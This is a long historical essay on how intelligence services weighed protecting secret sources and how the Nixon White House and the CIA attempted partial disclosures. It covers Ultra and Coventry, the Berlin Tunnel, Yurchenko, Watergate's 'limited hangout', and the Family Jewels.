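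During the Second World War, British forces in the Mediterranean often used a cover story to protect Ultra, the intelligence that came from decrypted messages. They learned the routes of enemy supply convoys from Ultra. Before attacking a convoy, they flew a reconnaissance aircraft over it so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them.

### Comparing the choices

Suppose an agent tells service B that service A can read one of B's diplomatic ciphers. If B changes the cipher at once, it prevents a loss worth 20, but A will ask who gave the secret away and has a 50% chance of catching the agent. B values the agent's future at 100. B could instead wait two months for its next routine change of ciphers. It would then prevent only three-quarters of the loss, but the risk to the agent would fall to 5%. (The figures are invented.)

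| Choice | Loss prevented | Expected cost of exposing the agent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the cipher at once | 20 | 50% of 100 = 50 | −30 |
| Wait for the routine change | 15 | 5% of 100 = 5 | 10 |
| Keep using the cipher | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B should wait for the routine change. If none were due, B should keep using the cipher unless the loss was worth more than 50.

The agent's value is the hardest figure to estimate. It includes his safety and the benefit B expects from his later reports, but B gets that benefit only if it acts on some of them instead of always saving the agent for something more important. Small risks also add up. If B takes ten separate risks of 5%, there is about a 40% chance that A will eventually catch the agent.

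### Coventry

The best-known story of accepting losses to protect a source is that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry to protect Ultra. The raid, on the night of 14 November 1940, killed more than 500 people. F. W. Winterbotham, an air force officer who had organised Ultra's distribution, made the story famous in *The Ultra Secret* (1974). He recalled that a message decrypted on the afternoon of the raid had named Coventry, leaving Churchill to decide whether to evacuate the city.

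Winterbotham was writing from memory, and historians reject his account because the wartime records contradict it. According to F. H. Hinsley's official history of British intelligence (1979), the decrypts warned of a very large raid by moonlight but did not identify Coventry as the target in time. Air intelligence officers thought London more likely. A captured German airman had spoken of a raid on Coventry and Birmingham, but said it would happen between 15 and 20 November. Churchill was leaving London that afternoon when he read the latest warning, and he turned back because he expected London to be bombed.

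Protecting Ultra would not have required sacrificing Coventry anyway. By mid-afternoon, British monitors had found that the Germans' radio navigation beams crossed over the city, so the air force could respond without revealing that Britain had read German messages. It sent up fighters and tried to jam the beams, with very little effect.

Showing that a government chose to let a disaster happen requires evidence that the people in charge knew enough to prevent it. People may assume the government made that choice when they learn that it had a secret source beforehand.

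### What the KGB let through in Berlin

The KGB did knowingly accept a large loss in Berlin. In 1951 the Soviets began moving their military messages from radio to landlines, which Western listening stations could not intercept. The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, planned to tap three cables by digging a 1,476-foot tunnel from the American sector into the Soviet one.

George Blake, one of the MI6 officers who heard the plan in October 1953, had begun working for the KGB while a prisoner in North Korea. The Spectator notes that he took the minutes at the first Anglo-American planning meeting. He told his Soviet case officer, Sergei Kondrashev, about the tunnel that winter, before the CIA's director approved it. According to the CIA's *The Berlin Tunnel*, the KGB's first priority was to protect Blake.

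The first tap began working in May 1955, and the operation lasted 11 months and 11 days. The KGB tightened security generally and sent a small team to find the tap secretly, which it did in late 1955. The KGB did not tell the GRU or the Stasi, the East German security service, about the tap. Pachesny's *The Soviet Rationale of Foregoing Disinformation* reports that even the KGB's chief in the area did not learn of the tunnel until more than a year after Blake's first report.

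The Soviet army therefore went on using the cables. The CIA's *The Berlin Tunnel Operation 1952-1956* (1968), an internal history, lists what the Americans and British learned:

- The Soviets had decided to create an East German army. The news reached Western negotiators at Geneva in October 1955, during a meeting of foreign ministers.
- The Soviet air force had doubled its bomber strength in Poland and was improving its ability to deliver nuclear weapons from East Germany.
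- The calls and messages identified several thousand Soviet officers, about 100 air force installations and several hundred people in the Soviet intelligence services.

The American army also considered the tunnel its best source of early warning of a Soviet attack.

The KGB had good reason to wait. In 1954 few people knew about the tunnel, and the CIA kept a list of them. If the Soviets had dug up the tap as soon as it was in place, investigators would have had a short list of suspects that included Blake. Once the tap was producing material, the CIA had to brief many more people, and it eventually gave clearance to almost 1,500 Americans. Blake also moved to Berlin, where he ran agents and had no part in the tunnel. Both changes made him a less obvious suspect.

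The KGB also expected to lose little from the tunnel. Suppose it valued Blake's future at 100 and thought that closing the tunnel early carried a 30% risk of exposing him. The expected loss from closing it early would be 30, so the KGB should have waited if it expected the tunnel to reveal secrets worth less than that. But the KGB underestimated how much the Americans could record and how well they could analyse it. The Americans kept working through the recordings until September 1958.

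It may have made a more basic mistake. The US National Security Agency's *The Berlin Tunnel* says that a flaw in Soviet teleprinters let analysts read enciphered messages, and that Blake had not heard of it. The Soviets became more careful on the telephone but not on the teleprinter. A CIA historian denies that the CIA could read enciphered traffic in this way, and the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

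The KGB may also have found the loss easier to accept because much of it fell on the army, which had no say in the decision.

### Whether the messages were genuine

After Blake's arrest in 1961, many writers assumed that the KGB had filled the cables with false information, reasoning that it would never have let the CIA hear so much that was true. Gary Keeley, a CIA historian who reviewed Steve Vogel's book *Betrayal in Berlin* in 2020, objects that none of these writers had documents from either side to support this.

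The evidence suggests that the tunnel material was genuine. Intelligence officials reached that conclusion when they re-examined it after Blake's arrest, and a former CIA officer who had worked on the tunnel wrote that independent sources had confirmed items from it. Kondrashev said that the KGB had sent no disinformation because too many people would have had to know, which would have endangered Blake. His account is fairly credible, because a KGB officer would have looked cleverer claiming to have fooled the CIA.

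The CIA also points to the volume of material, which included about 40,000 hours of telephone calls. Nobody could have invented all of that, but the KGB could have slipped a few false messages in among thousands of true ones. Keeley concedes that the question may not be settled.

On present evidence, the KGB knew about the tap but did not control what passed through it. An analyst who discovers that an adversary knew about a source still has to find out whether the adversary changed its material.

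### An accident that convinced the CIA

Early in 1956 the KGB planned to discover the tap "accidentally". The Irish Times' *In Cold War game, the CIA coup was not all it seemed* reports that the KGB had worried that finding the tunnel too soon would arouse suspicion. Heavy rain that April flooded several cables and gave it an excuse. One of the cables the Americans had tapped, already in poor condition, kept failing. Shortly before one in the morning on 22 April, 40 or 50 men began digging along the road above the tap.

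The Americans listened through a microphone in the tap chamber. The soldiers and technicians who broke into the chamber took it for a manhole, and one of them wondered whether somebody had built it during the war. Two Soviet signals officers discussed the repairs by telephone at about half past two and sounded relaxed. The diggers did not realise there was a shaft below them until almost noon. The CIA staff running the project studied these conversations and concluded in August that the discovery was "purely fortuitous" and that no traitor in either service had caused it.

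They were probably right that the men at the site knew nothing. But the KGB would have kept a signals crew ignorant if it was protecting a mole, so the crew's surprise was about as likely with a mole as without one. Only the conversations of the few KGB officers who knew about Blake could have settled the question, and those officers had no reason to discuss him on a cable they knew the CIA had tapped.

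Blake spied for five more years and betrayed many MI6 agents. The evidence against him came from Michael Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who began sending information to the CIA before he defected. It included a list of names that someone could have copied from the Warsaw telephone book. A CIA researcher reportedly noticed that British intelligence had sent the agency almost the same list about a year earlier, which meant the Soviet bloc had got it from secret British files. Blake confessed in 1961 and pleaded guilty. According to the Foreign Office Historians' *What's the Context?* (2016), he served five years of a 42-year sentence, then escaped over the prison wall on a ladder made from knitting needles.

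The KGB had protected Blake from suspicion over the tunnel, but it could not stop a Polish officer from giving the CIA evidence unrelated to the tunnel.

### Yurchenko and the two former employees

Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, defected in Rome on 1 August 1985. Aldrich Ames, who had sold the identities of the CIA's Soviet agents to the KGB seven weeks earlier, was one of the first people to question him. Washingtonian's *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind* (2018) reports that Ames had taken Yurchenko to a safe house before the FBI's man reached the air base.

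Yurchenko gave the Americans leads to two Soviet spies. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee, had betrayed Tolkachev, the Moscow radar engineer. Ronald Pelton, a former NSA analyst, had sold the Soviets secrets about American electronic listening posts. Howard escaped FBI surveillance and fled to the Soviet Union. When FBI agents confronted Pelton that November, they played him a recording of his 1980 calls to the Soviet embassy. He admitted taking $35,000 and reportedly thought they wanted him as a double agent. A court later sentenced him to life in prison.

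Yurchenko did not name Ames. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he reportedly said that no current CIA employee was working for the Soviets. In early November he appeared at the Soviet embassy in Washington and told reporters that the CIA had kidnapped him and held him for three months.

Some American officials concluded that the KGB had sent Yurchenko. Intelligence sources quoted in the 1985 article *Yurchenko Defection Grows Suspect* called Howard and Pelton "dead cases" that Moscow had given up to make him believable. In Time's *The Spy Who Returned to the Cold*, a former CIA counterintelligence official argued that a real defector with Yurchenko's access would have caused a flood of arrests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yurchenko* added that Soviet leaders would not have risked putting him in front of reporters two weeks before a summit unless they were sure of him. After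 Ames's arrest in 1994, a commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1994) described the defection as a planned KGB operation.

The KGB had little to lose by exposing Howard and Pelton, because neither could bring it new secrets from inside his old agency. But exposing them could still hurt the KGB. Pelton's life sentence might discourage other volunteers, and the Americans could now work out what he had betrayed and try to repair the damage. Howard was still useful after he fled, and Orleans suggests in the CIA's journal that he may have advised the KGB on its dangles, but the KGB could not have known in August that he would get away.

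Howard's exposure also gave the CIA an explanation for Tolkachev's arrest that did not involve a current employee. This helped Ames, but the explanation was true, and an honest defector would have given it too.

It is unclear how much Yurchenko contributed. *The Double Defector*, a blog article, says that he passed an initial test of questions the Americans could already answer, and that he supplied information on almost 60 KGB assets. If that is right, the sceptics were wrong to call his information meagre, but the total would mean more if we knew how many of those assets were still active and unknown to the FBI.

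The way he left is better evidence that he was genuine. If the KGB had sent him to persuade the CIA that it had no mole, it would have needed the CIA to keep believing him. His return to Moscow after three months cast doubt on everything he had said, including his assurance about current employees. The publicity also made Americans more worried about spies, which was dangerous for Ames. Sending him would also have meant leaving a colonel who knew real secrets in American hands, when the KGB was afraid to use staff officers as dangles even at home.

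Yurchenko's performance for reporters does not show that the KGB controlled him, because a defector who had changed his mind would also have tried hard to convince people he had been kidnapped. His life might have depended on it. He was probably genuine, though the discovery of Ames has raised doubts even among people who think so. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that he still believed in Yurchenko but was having second thoughts.

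### What would tell a sacrifice from an honest lead

A KGB officer would have named Howard and Pelton and left out Ames whether he was protecting Ames or had never heard of him. The CIA could therefore confirm every detail about the two former employees without learning which was true of Yurchenko.

To tell the difference, the CIA needed to know what he knew. His rank made it plausible that he had heard of a mole in the CIA. But the KGB had not told its own regional chief about the Berlin Tunnel for more than a year, and Ames had been spying for only a few months. A KGB record of who knew about Ames in the summer of 1985 would be far stronger evidence than the name of another former employee.

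Without such a record, investigators had to judge Yurchenko's assurance separately from his leads, as with Zhomov's explanation for the arrests and his list of arrested agents. The CIA first had to ask Yurchenko how he would have known if the KGB had a spy among current CIA employees.

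## Watergate's modified limited hangout and why it failed

President Nixon secretly taped the conversations in which he and his aides planned a partial disclosure about Watergate, so anyone can now compare what they meant to admit with what they knew. The CIA had no comparable record of what Yurchenko knew when he exposed two Soviet spies.

On 17 June 1972, police arrested five men inside the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. One of them, James McCord, was the security chief of Nixon's re-election committee. E. Howard Hunt, the former CIA officer, and Gordon Liddy, a lawyer at the committee, had directed the burglars. Nixon won the election easily that November. By March 1973 all seven men had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and Judge John Sirica was about to sentence them. A Senate committee under Sam Ervin was preparing hearings.

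### What the White House was protecting

On the morning of 21 March, John Dean, the White House counsel, warned Nixon of a "cancer" close to the presidency. In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting Among the President, John Dean*, Dean explains that the burglars had demanded money after their arrest. John Mitchell, the former attorney general who had run the campaign, had started the payments. Dean, chief of staff H. R. Haldeman and domestic policy adviser John Ehrlichman had been involved, and Dean called this an obstruction of justice.

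Hunt now wanted about $120,000 more and threatened to reveal what he had done for Ehrlichman if he didn't get it. That included breaking into the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Dean thought the defendants would cost a million dollars over two years. "We could get that," Nixon replied. Time's *Watergate*, a 1974 selection from the conversations, cites grand jury testimony that Hunt's lawyer received $75,000 a few hours later. The next day Mitchell told Ehrlichman that Hunt was no longer a "problem".

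Dean was less worried about the burglary itself. He said he believed that nobody in the White House had known of it beforehand, but when Nixon asked about Gordon Strachan, Haldeman's assistant, Dean said he thought Strachan had known. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting Between the President and H.R. Haldeman*, Haldeman summarized Dean's view the next morning as being that the White House was culpable only for a possible obstruction of justice after the crime, and that investigators would probably not get that far if the aides kept containing the affair.

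The protected secret was therefore mainly the money. A report on who had planned the burglary could be detailed and largely accurate without mentioning the money.

### The plan of 22 March

Ehrlichman proposed such a report late on the afternoon of 21 March. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript of that meeting, he wanted a credible document that would have "the effect of trimming the scope" of the Senate's inquiry. Nixon asked Dean to keep it "very general", because in a specific report one fact would prove another. But Nixon accepted that the report would have to include some admission about Donald Segretti, who had played dirty tricks on Democratic candidates, and Dwight Chapin, a White House aide linked to him. This would have done Nixon little harm, because newspapers had reported the connection the previous October and Chapin had already left the White House.

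Ehrlichman also suggested a public denial that anyone in the White House had known of the burglary, planned it or helped with it. He added that this was true "as for that transaction", and Nixon laughed and repeated the phrase. If Dean was right about Strachan, the denial would have been false even about the burglary.

Nixon, Dean, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Mitchell met on the afternoon of 22 March and settled on a plan with four parts:

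1. Dean would go to Camp David, the President's country retreat, and write a report about the White House staff, leaving out the campaign.
2. Nixon would give the report to the Senate committee, without publishing it, and then refuse to comment.
3. The committee would agree in return to question Nixon's aides in private.
4. If more of the story came out later, Nixon would say that he had relied on Dean's report and was surprised. In Ehrlichman's version he would then announce that he was going to "fire A, B, C, and D".

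Ehrlichman had wanted to publish the report. Dean objected that reporters would go through it day after day and ask about each item, such as why someone had telephoned Ehrlichman about the burglary. The senators would have less opportunity to do that in private.

Nixon had been refusing to let his staff testify, citing executive privilege, a president's right to keep advice confidential. Haldeman thought this was a mistake, because people watching the news at home would wonder why aides with nothing to hide couldn't talk. He also saw that if Nixon let only harmless witnesses testify, the senators could infer that the others were dangerous. This is the inference behind the economists' unravelling result. The group decided that everyone should testify except Dean, whose work as a lawyer gave him a respectable reason to stay silent.

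Near the end of the conversation, Nixon asked Dean whether he wanted to "let it hang out, so to speak". Dean said it wasn't really that. In the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript, Haldeman then called it "a limited hang out", Dean repeated the phrase, and Ehrlichman changed it to "a modified limited hang out". Dean told Nixon that the most important thing was that the plan was getting him "up above and away from it". When Nixon asked why they now supported a disclosure they had recently rejected, Dean blamed "the lack of alternatives, or a body", and people laughed.

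Nixon and Dean had already talked about "the hang-out road" on 13 March, nine days before Haldeman added the word "limited". This makes it somewhat more likely that Haldeman coined "limited hangout", the phrase Marchetti later defined as spy jargon.

### A conclusion before the report

Nixon also asked what his aides should do if a grand jury called them. Ehrlichman told him to base his defence on the report. "And the report says, 'Nobody was involved,'" he added, and said Nixon would have to stay consistent with that. But Dean had not written the Watergate part of the report, and had said earlier in the meeting that he didn't know whether he could.

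The planned report would have combined true admissions about Segretti with a false conclusion about Watergate that many people could contradict. On 21 March Dean had listed the defendants, their lawyers, some of their wives and several secretaries as people who knew something. As an invented example, suppose that twelve people could expose the payments and that each had a 90% chance of staying silent for a year. If they decided independently, the chance that all twelve would stay silent was only 28%.

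The people involved were watching one another. Dean told Nixon that people were starting to protect themselves, and that Chapin, former White House aide Charles Colson and Herbert Kalmbach, who had raised money for the defendants, had hired lawyers or wanted to. Once one person talked, the others could expect silence to protect them less.

The plan also depended on Dean while giving him a strong reason to abandon it. Nixon would be safe if he could show that he had trusted Dean's report, but if the report turned out to be false, Dean would be blamed for deceiving the President.

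### How the evidence got out

**McCord's letter.** McCord had written to Sirica on 19 March, three days before the meeting, but nobody at the meeting mentioned it. Sirica read the letter aloud in court on 23 March. In it, McCord wrote that the defendants had come under political pressure to plead guilty and that there had been perjury. Avoice, an online library of the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, reproduces a House member's account of the letter.

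Dean had warned Nixon that McCord was accepting no money and was therefore "not a bought man right now". He had also predicted that Sirica would speak about higher officials at the sentencing and might offer shorter sentences to men who talked. Sirica imposed long provisional sentences on Hunt and the other burglars and postponed sentencing McCord.

The White House had now lost control of one defendant's testimony. McCord knew about senior officials' involvement mostly from what Liddy had told him, so his word alone would not have convicted them. But he had reported perjury at the trial, which prosecutors could investigate by recalling the witnesses.

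Jeb Magruder, the campaign's deputy director, was one of those witnesses. Dean had told Nixon that Magruder had lied to the grand jury, and on 27 March Nixon's aides discussed how to handle him. Ehrlichman suggested that Magruder seek immunity and take the blame without implicating anyone else. According to Time, Magruder instead told prosecutors that he had lied and described the roles of Mitchell and Dean.

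Dean went to Camp David but never completed the report. He hired a criminal lawyer, who contacted the prosecutors in early April, and within days Dean was talking to them himself. By mid-April he had told them about the break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The government had to disclose this to the judge in Ellsberg's trial, who dismissed the case in May.

McCord could describe the pressure on the burglars, but Dean could say who had arranged the money and what Nixon had said about it. He had also taken documents with him, which he put in a bank deposit box before giving Sirica the keys. Because Dean wanted immunity and had helped to run the cover-up, prosecutors needed to check his account against other evidence.

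**The April resignations.** On 30 April Nixon announced that Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Richard Kleindienst, the attorney general, had resigned and that Dean was leaving too. This resembled the fourth part of the plan, in which Nixon would dismiss people and express surprise. But he had no report to rely on, and Dean, who was supposed to have written it, had become a witness against him.

The White House also lost its advance knowledge of the investigation. Dean had told Nixon that he had known which witnesses the grand jury would call and what the prosecutors would ask them, and that Henry Petersen, who ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, had kept him informed. The new attorney general, Elliot Richardson, had to appoint an independent prosecutor to win the Senate's approval. He chose Archibald Cox, a law professor who had no reason to tell the White House what he planned to ask.

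On 22 March Mitchell told Nixon that the senators would get "everything but the public spectacle", but the Senate hearings opened on national television on 17 May. By the end of May Nixon had given up both the private sessions and the use of executive privilege to stop testimony about possible crimes.

Dean testified publicly for five days in late June and described the conversation about a million dollars. He placed it on 13 March instead of 21 March, and under questioning he conceded that he was only inferring that Nixon had known of the cover-up in September 1972. Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Mitchell disputed much of his testimony, so senators still had to decide whom to believe.

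The White House had tried to discredit Dean by giving the committee its own summary of his meetings with Nixon. The summary was so detailed that staff investigators wondered where it came from. Dean had also testified that he suspected Nixon had recorded him in April. On 13 July the investigators asked Alexander Butterfield, a former aide to Haldeman, about recordings. Butterfield, who had helped install Nixon's taping system in 1971, told them about it and repeated his answer in public three days later.

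The tapes were evidence that Dean could not have shaped, because he hadn't known he was being recorded. Nixon had known, so remarks in which he seemed to defend himself deserve some caution. Remarks that incriminated him are stronger evidence, because he had no reason to invent them. The White House still held the recordings, but it could no longer keep investigators from asking for them.

### The edited transcripts

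Cox demanded nine recordings. In October 1973 Nixon offered summaries instead, which an elderly senator would check. When Cox refused, Nixon had him dismissed. The public reaction forced Nixon to surrender most of the tapes. His lawyers said two of the conversations had never been recorded, and another recording had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes.

In February 1974, according to Watergate.info, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 4 to have its Judiciary Committee investigate whether to impeach the President. The committee subpoenaed 42 more conversations. On 29 April Nixon announced on television that he would release edited transcripts. The published text filled a single blue book, but the Tribune reported that he had the transcripts stacked beside him in 50 black leather volumes. It also reported that he had offered ranking House members access to the tapes.

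This second partial disclosure was much larger than Dean's report would have been. It included the talk of paying Hunt and did Nixon great harm. Like the March 1973 plan, it let him decide what others would see. But the committee already had recordings of some of the conversations, and its staff made their own transcripts.

The result was the House Judiciary Committee's *Comparison of White House and Judiciary Committee Transcripts of Eight Recorded Presidential Conversations* (1974). It sets passages from the two versions side by side, without listing every difference or saying what caused them. These are some of the most important:

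| Conversation | Committee's transcript | White House's published version |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 1972 | Nixon says the Washington Post will have "damnable, damnable problems" and mentions renewing its television licence | Nothing |
| 13 March 1973 | Nixon asks whether it is too late for "the hang-out road" and answers that it is | Dean gives the answer |
| 21 March 1973 | Nixon says "We're all in on it" | Nothing |
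| 21 March 1973 | Haldeman says Magruder is the one they "pretty much have to give up" | Nothing |
| 22 March 1973 | Nixon speaks of flexibility to "get on with the coverup plan" | He wants to "get off the coverup line" |
| 22 March 1973 | Ehrlichman says "a modified limited hang out" | Dean says it is "not an absolute hang out" |
| 22 March 1973 | Nixon says "I want you all to stonewall it" | Nothing |

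The "stonewall it" passage was part of a much longer omission. The White House version ended as the group began to break up, leaving out everything that followed, mostly a conversation between Nixon and Mitchell. Nixon told Mitchell that he didn't care what happened, and that the men could plead the Fifth Amendment, "cover-up or anything else", if it would save the plan. He then said he would prefer to do it "the other way", especially if the story was going to come out anyway. Quoting only the first statement makes him sound more decided than he was, but that statement still shows the President approving a cover-up. The public could not read either statement until the committee released its transcript in July 1974.

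It is harder to show that somebody left the passage out deliberately. There is good evidence that the White House deliberately cut the threat against the Post, because it had included that passage in the transcripts it gave to the special prosecutor in January and the committee in March, then removed it before publication. It may have considered the passage irrelevant to Watergate, but it certainly knew the words were on the tape. The end of the 22 March conversation, however, was missing from the earlier transcripts too. A typist could have stopped when the meeting seemed to be over, or someone could have seen what followed and ended the transcript there.

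Many of the smaller differences look like honest mistakes, because the recordings were poor and some errors did not help Nixon. In one conversation, the committee's staff heard Dean worry that witnesses would "take the Fifth Amendment", while the White House version has him worrying that they would "tell the truth". Time, using the White House text, thought Nixon's order to "get it" during the discussion of Hunt's money might be his most impeachable remark. In the committee's version, he says to get it "in a way that", then breaks off and asks who will talk to Hunt, which sounds less like a clear command. But moments earlier in the same version, he says they had better get Hunt's payment done "fast".

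The long omissions are more suspicious than the misheard words because they removed a threat against a newspaper and an instruction to stonewall. They do not prove who decided to leave out those passages or why.

Nixon's offer to let ranking members listen did not satisfy the committee, which voted 20 to 18 on 1 May to tell him he had failed to comply with its subpoena. Its members knew that the tapes existed and which conversations Nixon had not turned over, so they could count his refusal against him.

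### The tapes case and the conversation of 23 June

Leon Jaworski, who had replaced Cox, wanted recordings of 64 conversations for the trial of Mitchell, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and others. Nixon claimed executive privilege, and on 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against him in *United States v. Nixon*. The justices, three of whom Nixon had appointed, accepted that presidents have this privilege, but held that a general wish for confidentiality must give way to a specific need for evidence in a criminal trial. A judge could examine the recordings in private and pass the relevant parts to Jaworski.

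After the ruling, Nixon could no longer choose what the prosecutors heard. On 5 August he released transcripts of three conversations with Haldeman from 23 June 1972, six days after the burglary. In one, Haldeman told him that the FBI was tracing the burglars' money and proposed that the CIA ask the FBI to stay out of it. Nixon agreed. The conversation was about protecting the campaign, although Nixon had publicly claimed to be concerned about national security.

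Nixon admitted that the recordings contradicted some of his earlier statements, and that he had listened to them in May without telling his own lawyers or the House Judiciary Committee what they contained. The committee had approved three articles of impeachment at the end of July, with ten Republicans voting against all of them. All ten now said they would support the article on obstruction of justice. Nixon resigned on 9 August. The committee completed its report, *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States* (1974), eleven days later.

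An honest report by Dean would not have contained this evidence. He was not in the room when Nixon and Haldeman spoke on 23 June, and neither of them mentioned the conversation when they discussed with him, nine months later, what the report should say.

### Whether fuller disclosure would have saved him

People often say that the cover-up, rather than the burglary, destroyed Nixon. He made a version of this argument on 22 March, in the passage missing from the White House transcript, when he told Mitchell that leaks, charges and innuendo would produce a story "a hell of a lot worse" than the one they could let out themselves.

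This view has good support. Nobody has shown that Nixon ordered the burglary or knew of it beforehand, and the evidence that ended his presidency concerned what he did afterwards. The ten Republicans had read the conversation about paying Hunt and still voted against impeachment. They changed their minds when they learned that Nixon had approved the obstruction at the start and had misled them about it for two years. If he had confessed early, he would not have had to explain two years of false statements.

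Others think the facts would have ruined Nixon however they came out. When Dean spoke of cutting out the cancer, Haldeman replied that this meant prison for Magruder and Dean and "probably me". Later in the same meeting, Ehrlichman suggested that Mitchell might make some disclosure of his own. Nixon asked what Mitchell could possibly disclose "that isn't going to blow something". An inquiry into Hunt and Liddy would also have uncovered the break-in at the psychiatrist's office, which men working under Ehrlichman had organised. Mitchell told the Senate that he had kept quiet partly to stop such "White House horrors" from coming out before the election.

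Nixon would probably have survived if he had told the FBI everything he knew and dismissed Mitchell and Magruder in the first few days after the arrests. He might have lost other aides over the break-in at the psychiatrist's office, but he had a large lead in the polls and had not yet obstructed the investigation. That opportunity lasted less than a week, until the conversation of 23 June.

By March 1973 a full account would have had to include that conversation, the payments and Nixon's own talk of raising a million dollars. He might still have stayed in office, since removing him would have required two-thirds of the Senate to vote against a president who had just won 49 states. But he would have admitted to crimes and probably sent his closest aides to prison. His argument for letting the story out would have been sound if the burglary had been his worst secret, but by then he had worse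 ones.

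## The CIA's Family Jewels and the Church Committee

James Schlesinger, who replaced Richard Helms as director of the CIA early in 1973, did not know what his agency had to hide, unlike Nixon's aides when they planned their partial disclosure about Watergate. On 9 May 1973, after press reports about the agency's dealings with Howard Hunt, Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that CIA technicians had given Hunt false identity papers and a disguise in 1971, shortly before the break-in at the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. He added that he might not yet have all the facts.

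### Twelve days in May

The same day, in *Memorandum for All CIA Employees from James R. Schlesinger* (1973), Schlesinger ordered everyone at the agency to report any activity, past or present, that "might be construed to be outside the legislative charter of this Agency". The charter, a 1947 law, barred the CIA from police work and internal security. He could only invite former employees to come forward.

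According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Family Jewels* (2013), he wanted to identify operations with "flap potential", meaning they could embarrass the agency. Employees were writing for their own director, so they had less reason to shape their accounts for outsiders, though they could still leave out anything that might get them into trouble.

The resulting file became known as the "family jewels". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University that obtains secret government documents, counts 693 pages, while the New York Sun's *CIA Releases 'Family Jewels,' Detailing Abuses in 60s, '70s* gives 702.

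The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting at which William Colby, who succeeded Schlesinger later in 1973, described how the agency had compiled the file. Philip Buchen, President Ford's lawyer, asked whether the report's date of 21 May, only twelve days after the order, hadn't left rather a short time. Colby replied that most of the "skeletons" had been in people's memories, and that it hadn't taken much to get them on paper. The file therefore depended on what serving employees remembered and chose to report, and was likely to be weakest on old projects whose staff had retired.

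In July 1973 Colby told Representative Lucien Nedzi and Senator Stuart Symington about the file, and gave Senator John Stennis a more general account. He recalled saying, "Here it is; we are not going to do it again." It is unclear whether he mentioned assassination plots. He did not tell the White House, and the public heard nothing about the file for another 17 months.

### Hersh's article and Colby's letter

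On 22 December 1974 the New York Times published Seymour Hersh's *Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces* (Hersh, 1974), which accused the CIA of a "massive, illegal domestic intelligence operation" against opponents of the Vietnam War. Hersh reported that the agency held files on at least 10,000 Americans. He also wrote that the check Schlesinger ordered had produced evidence of dozens of other illegal activities, including break-ins, wiretaps and secret inspection of mail.

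Hersh could not obtain details of the break-ins and wiretaps, or establish whether the president had authorised the surveillance. But he reported that the CIA had looked into its own past and found something, so the agency could no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

Ford demanded an explanation. Colby replied on 24 December in *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Colby to President Ford*. He said it was inaccurate to call the activity "massive", but he gave a figure of 9,944 files, almost exactly what Hersh had reported. He explained that the CIA had been investigating possible foreign support for American dissidents. It had placed agents in dissident groups to build credentials for work abroad, and the agents had also reported on the Americans they met. He admitted break-ins, wiretaps and mail opening, and called the improper actions "few".

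Colby did not mention CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. He had an innocent reason, since Ford had asked for comments on the Times article and Hersh had not written about assassination. Colby also said that his list covered matters related to the article, and he offered to brief Ford fully. On 25 December Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told Ford that he and Colby had discussed other questionable activities unrelated to the article.

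On 31 December Colby and the CIA's general counsel met Laurence Silberman, the acting attorney general. A Justice Department memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Intelligence* file lists what they told him. The list includes plots against Fidel Castro of Cuba, Patrice Lumumba of the Congo and Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, and the imprisonment of a Russian defector, evidently Nosenko.

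The memorandum also shows how Colby's letter had made the agency look better than it should have. He had told Ford that an attorney general approved the mail opening, but CIA records showed only that Helms had discussed it with one. He had described a third of the 9,944 files as FBI reports on American Communists, but in the memorandum he describes them as reports on people in the peace movement and says he doesn't know why the CIA kept them. He also told Silberman that he considered the whole programme "worthless" as intelligence, which he had left out of the letter.

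Colby met Ford on 3 January 1975. Near the end of the meeting, after Ford had described his plan for a commission of inquiry, Colby told him that the CIA had run operations to assassinate foreign leaders but had "never succeeded". The targets he named included Castro, Trujillo and General René Schneider of Chile. Trujillo and Schneider had both died violently, so "never succeeded" could only mean that the CIA had not killed them itself. It left open how close the CIA had been to their killers.

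### The Rockefeller report and its missing 86 pages

Ford appointed Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to lead the commission investigating the CIA's activities inside the United States. Ford then let slip to a group of newspaper editors that the agency had plotted assassinations. Rockefeller tried to keep the subject out of the inquiry, but the other commissioners outvoted him.

The National Security Archive's *Gerald Ford White House Altered Rockefeller Commission Report* (2016) shows from internal documents how the White House kept control. Buchen authorised the commission to investigate the plots on condition that it send the results through him to the president before anyone decided whether to publish them. The staff wrote 86 pages, mostly about Cuba and the Dominican Republic. White House officials led by Richard Cheney, then deputy chief of staff, removed those pages before the report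 came out in June 1975.

Instead of the 86 pages, the public got a short statement that the commission had not had time to cover the subject. This was partly true. David Belin, the staff director, had called the work incomplete because of the deadline and because the White House's National Security Council had not let him see all its records. But the statement omitted the fact that the White House had cut a section the staff had already written.

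Cheney's office also changed the commission's conclusions. The commission had called several activities unlawful, but the White House wrote instead that the CIA had exceeded its authority. The commission had also found the files on dissenters improper, and the White House changed this to say that only "many" of the records appeared unjustified. It made one finding harsher, by calling the agency's drug experiments illegal.

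Even so, the Rockefeller Commission's published report contained a good deal that Colby had not told Ford in his letter. For example, it described three smaller mail projects in San Francisco, Hawaii and New Orleans, besides the main one in New York.

Peter Clapper, the commission's head of public affairs, had correctly warned Belin that leaving out the plots would look like a cover-up and make people doubt the rest of the report. According to Time's *Rocky's Probe*, Senator Frank Church, who was leading a separate Senate inquiry, complained that the commission had "finessed" the subject. The partial disclosure failed because reporters already knew from Ford's slip what was missing, and they kept asking until Ford agreed to give the material to Church's committee.

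### What the Church Committee found

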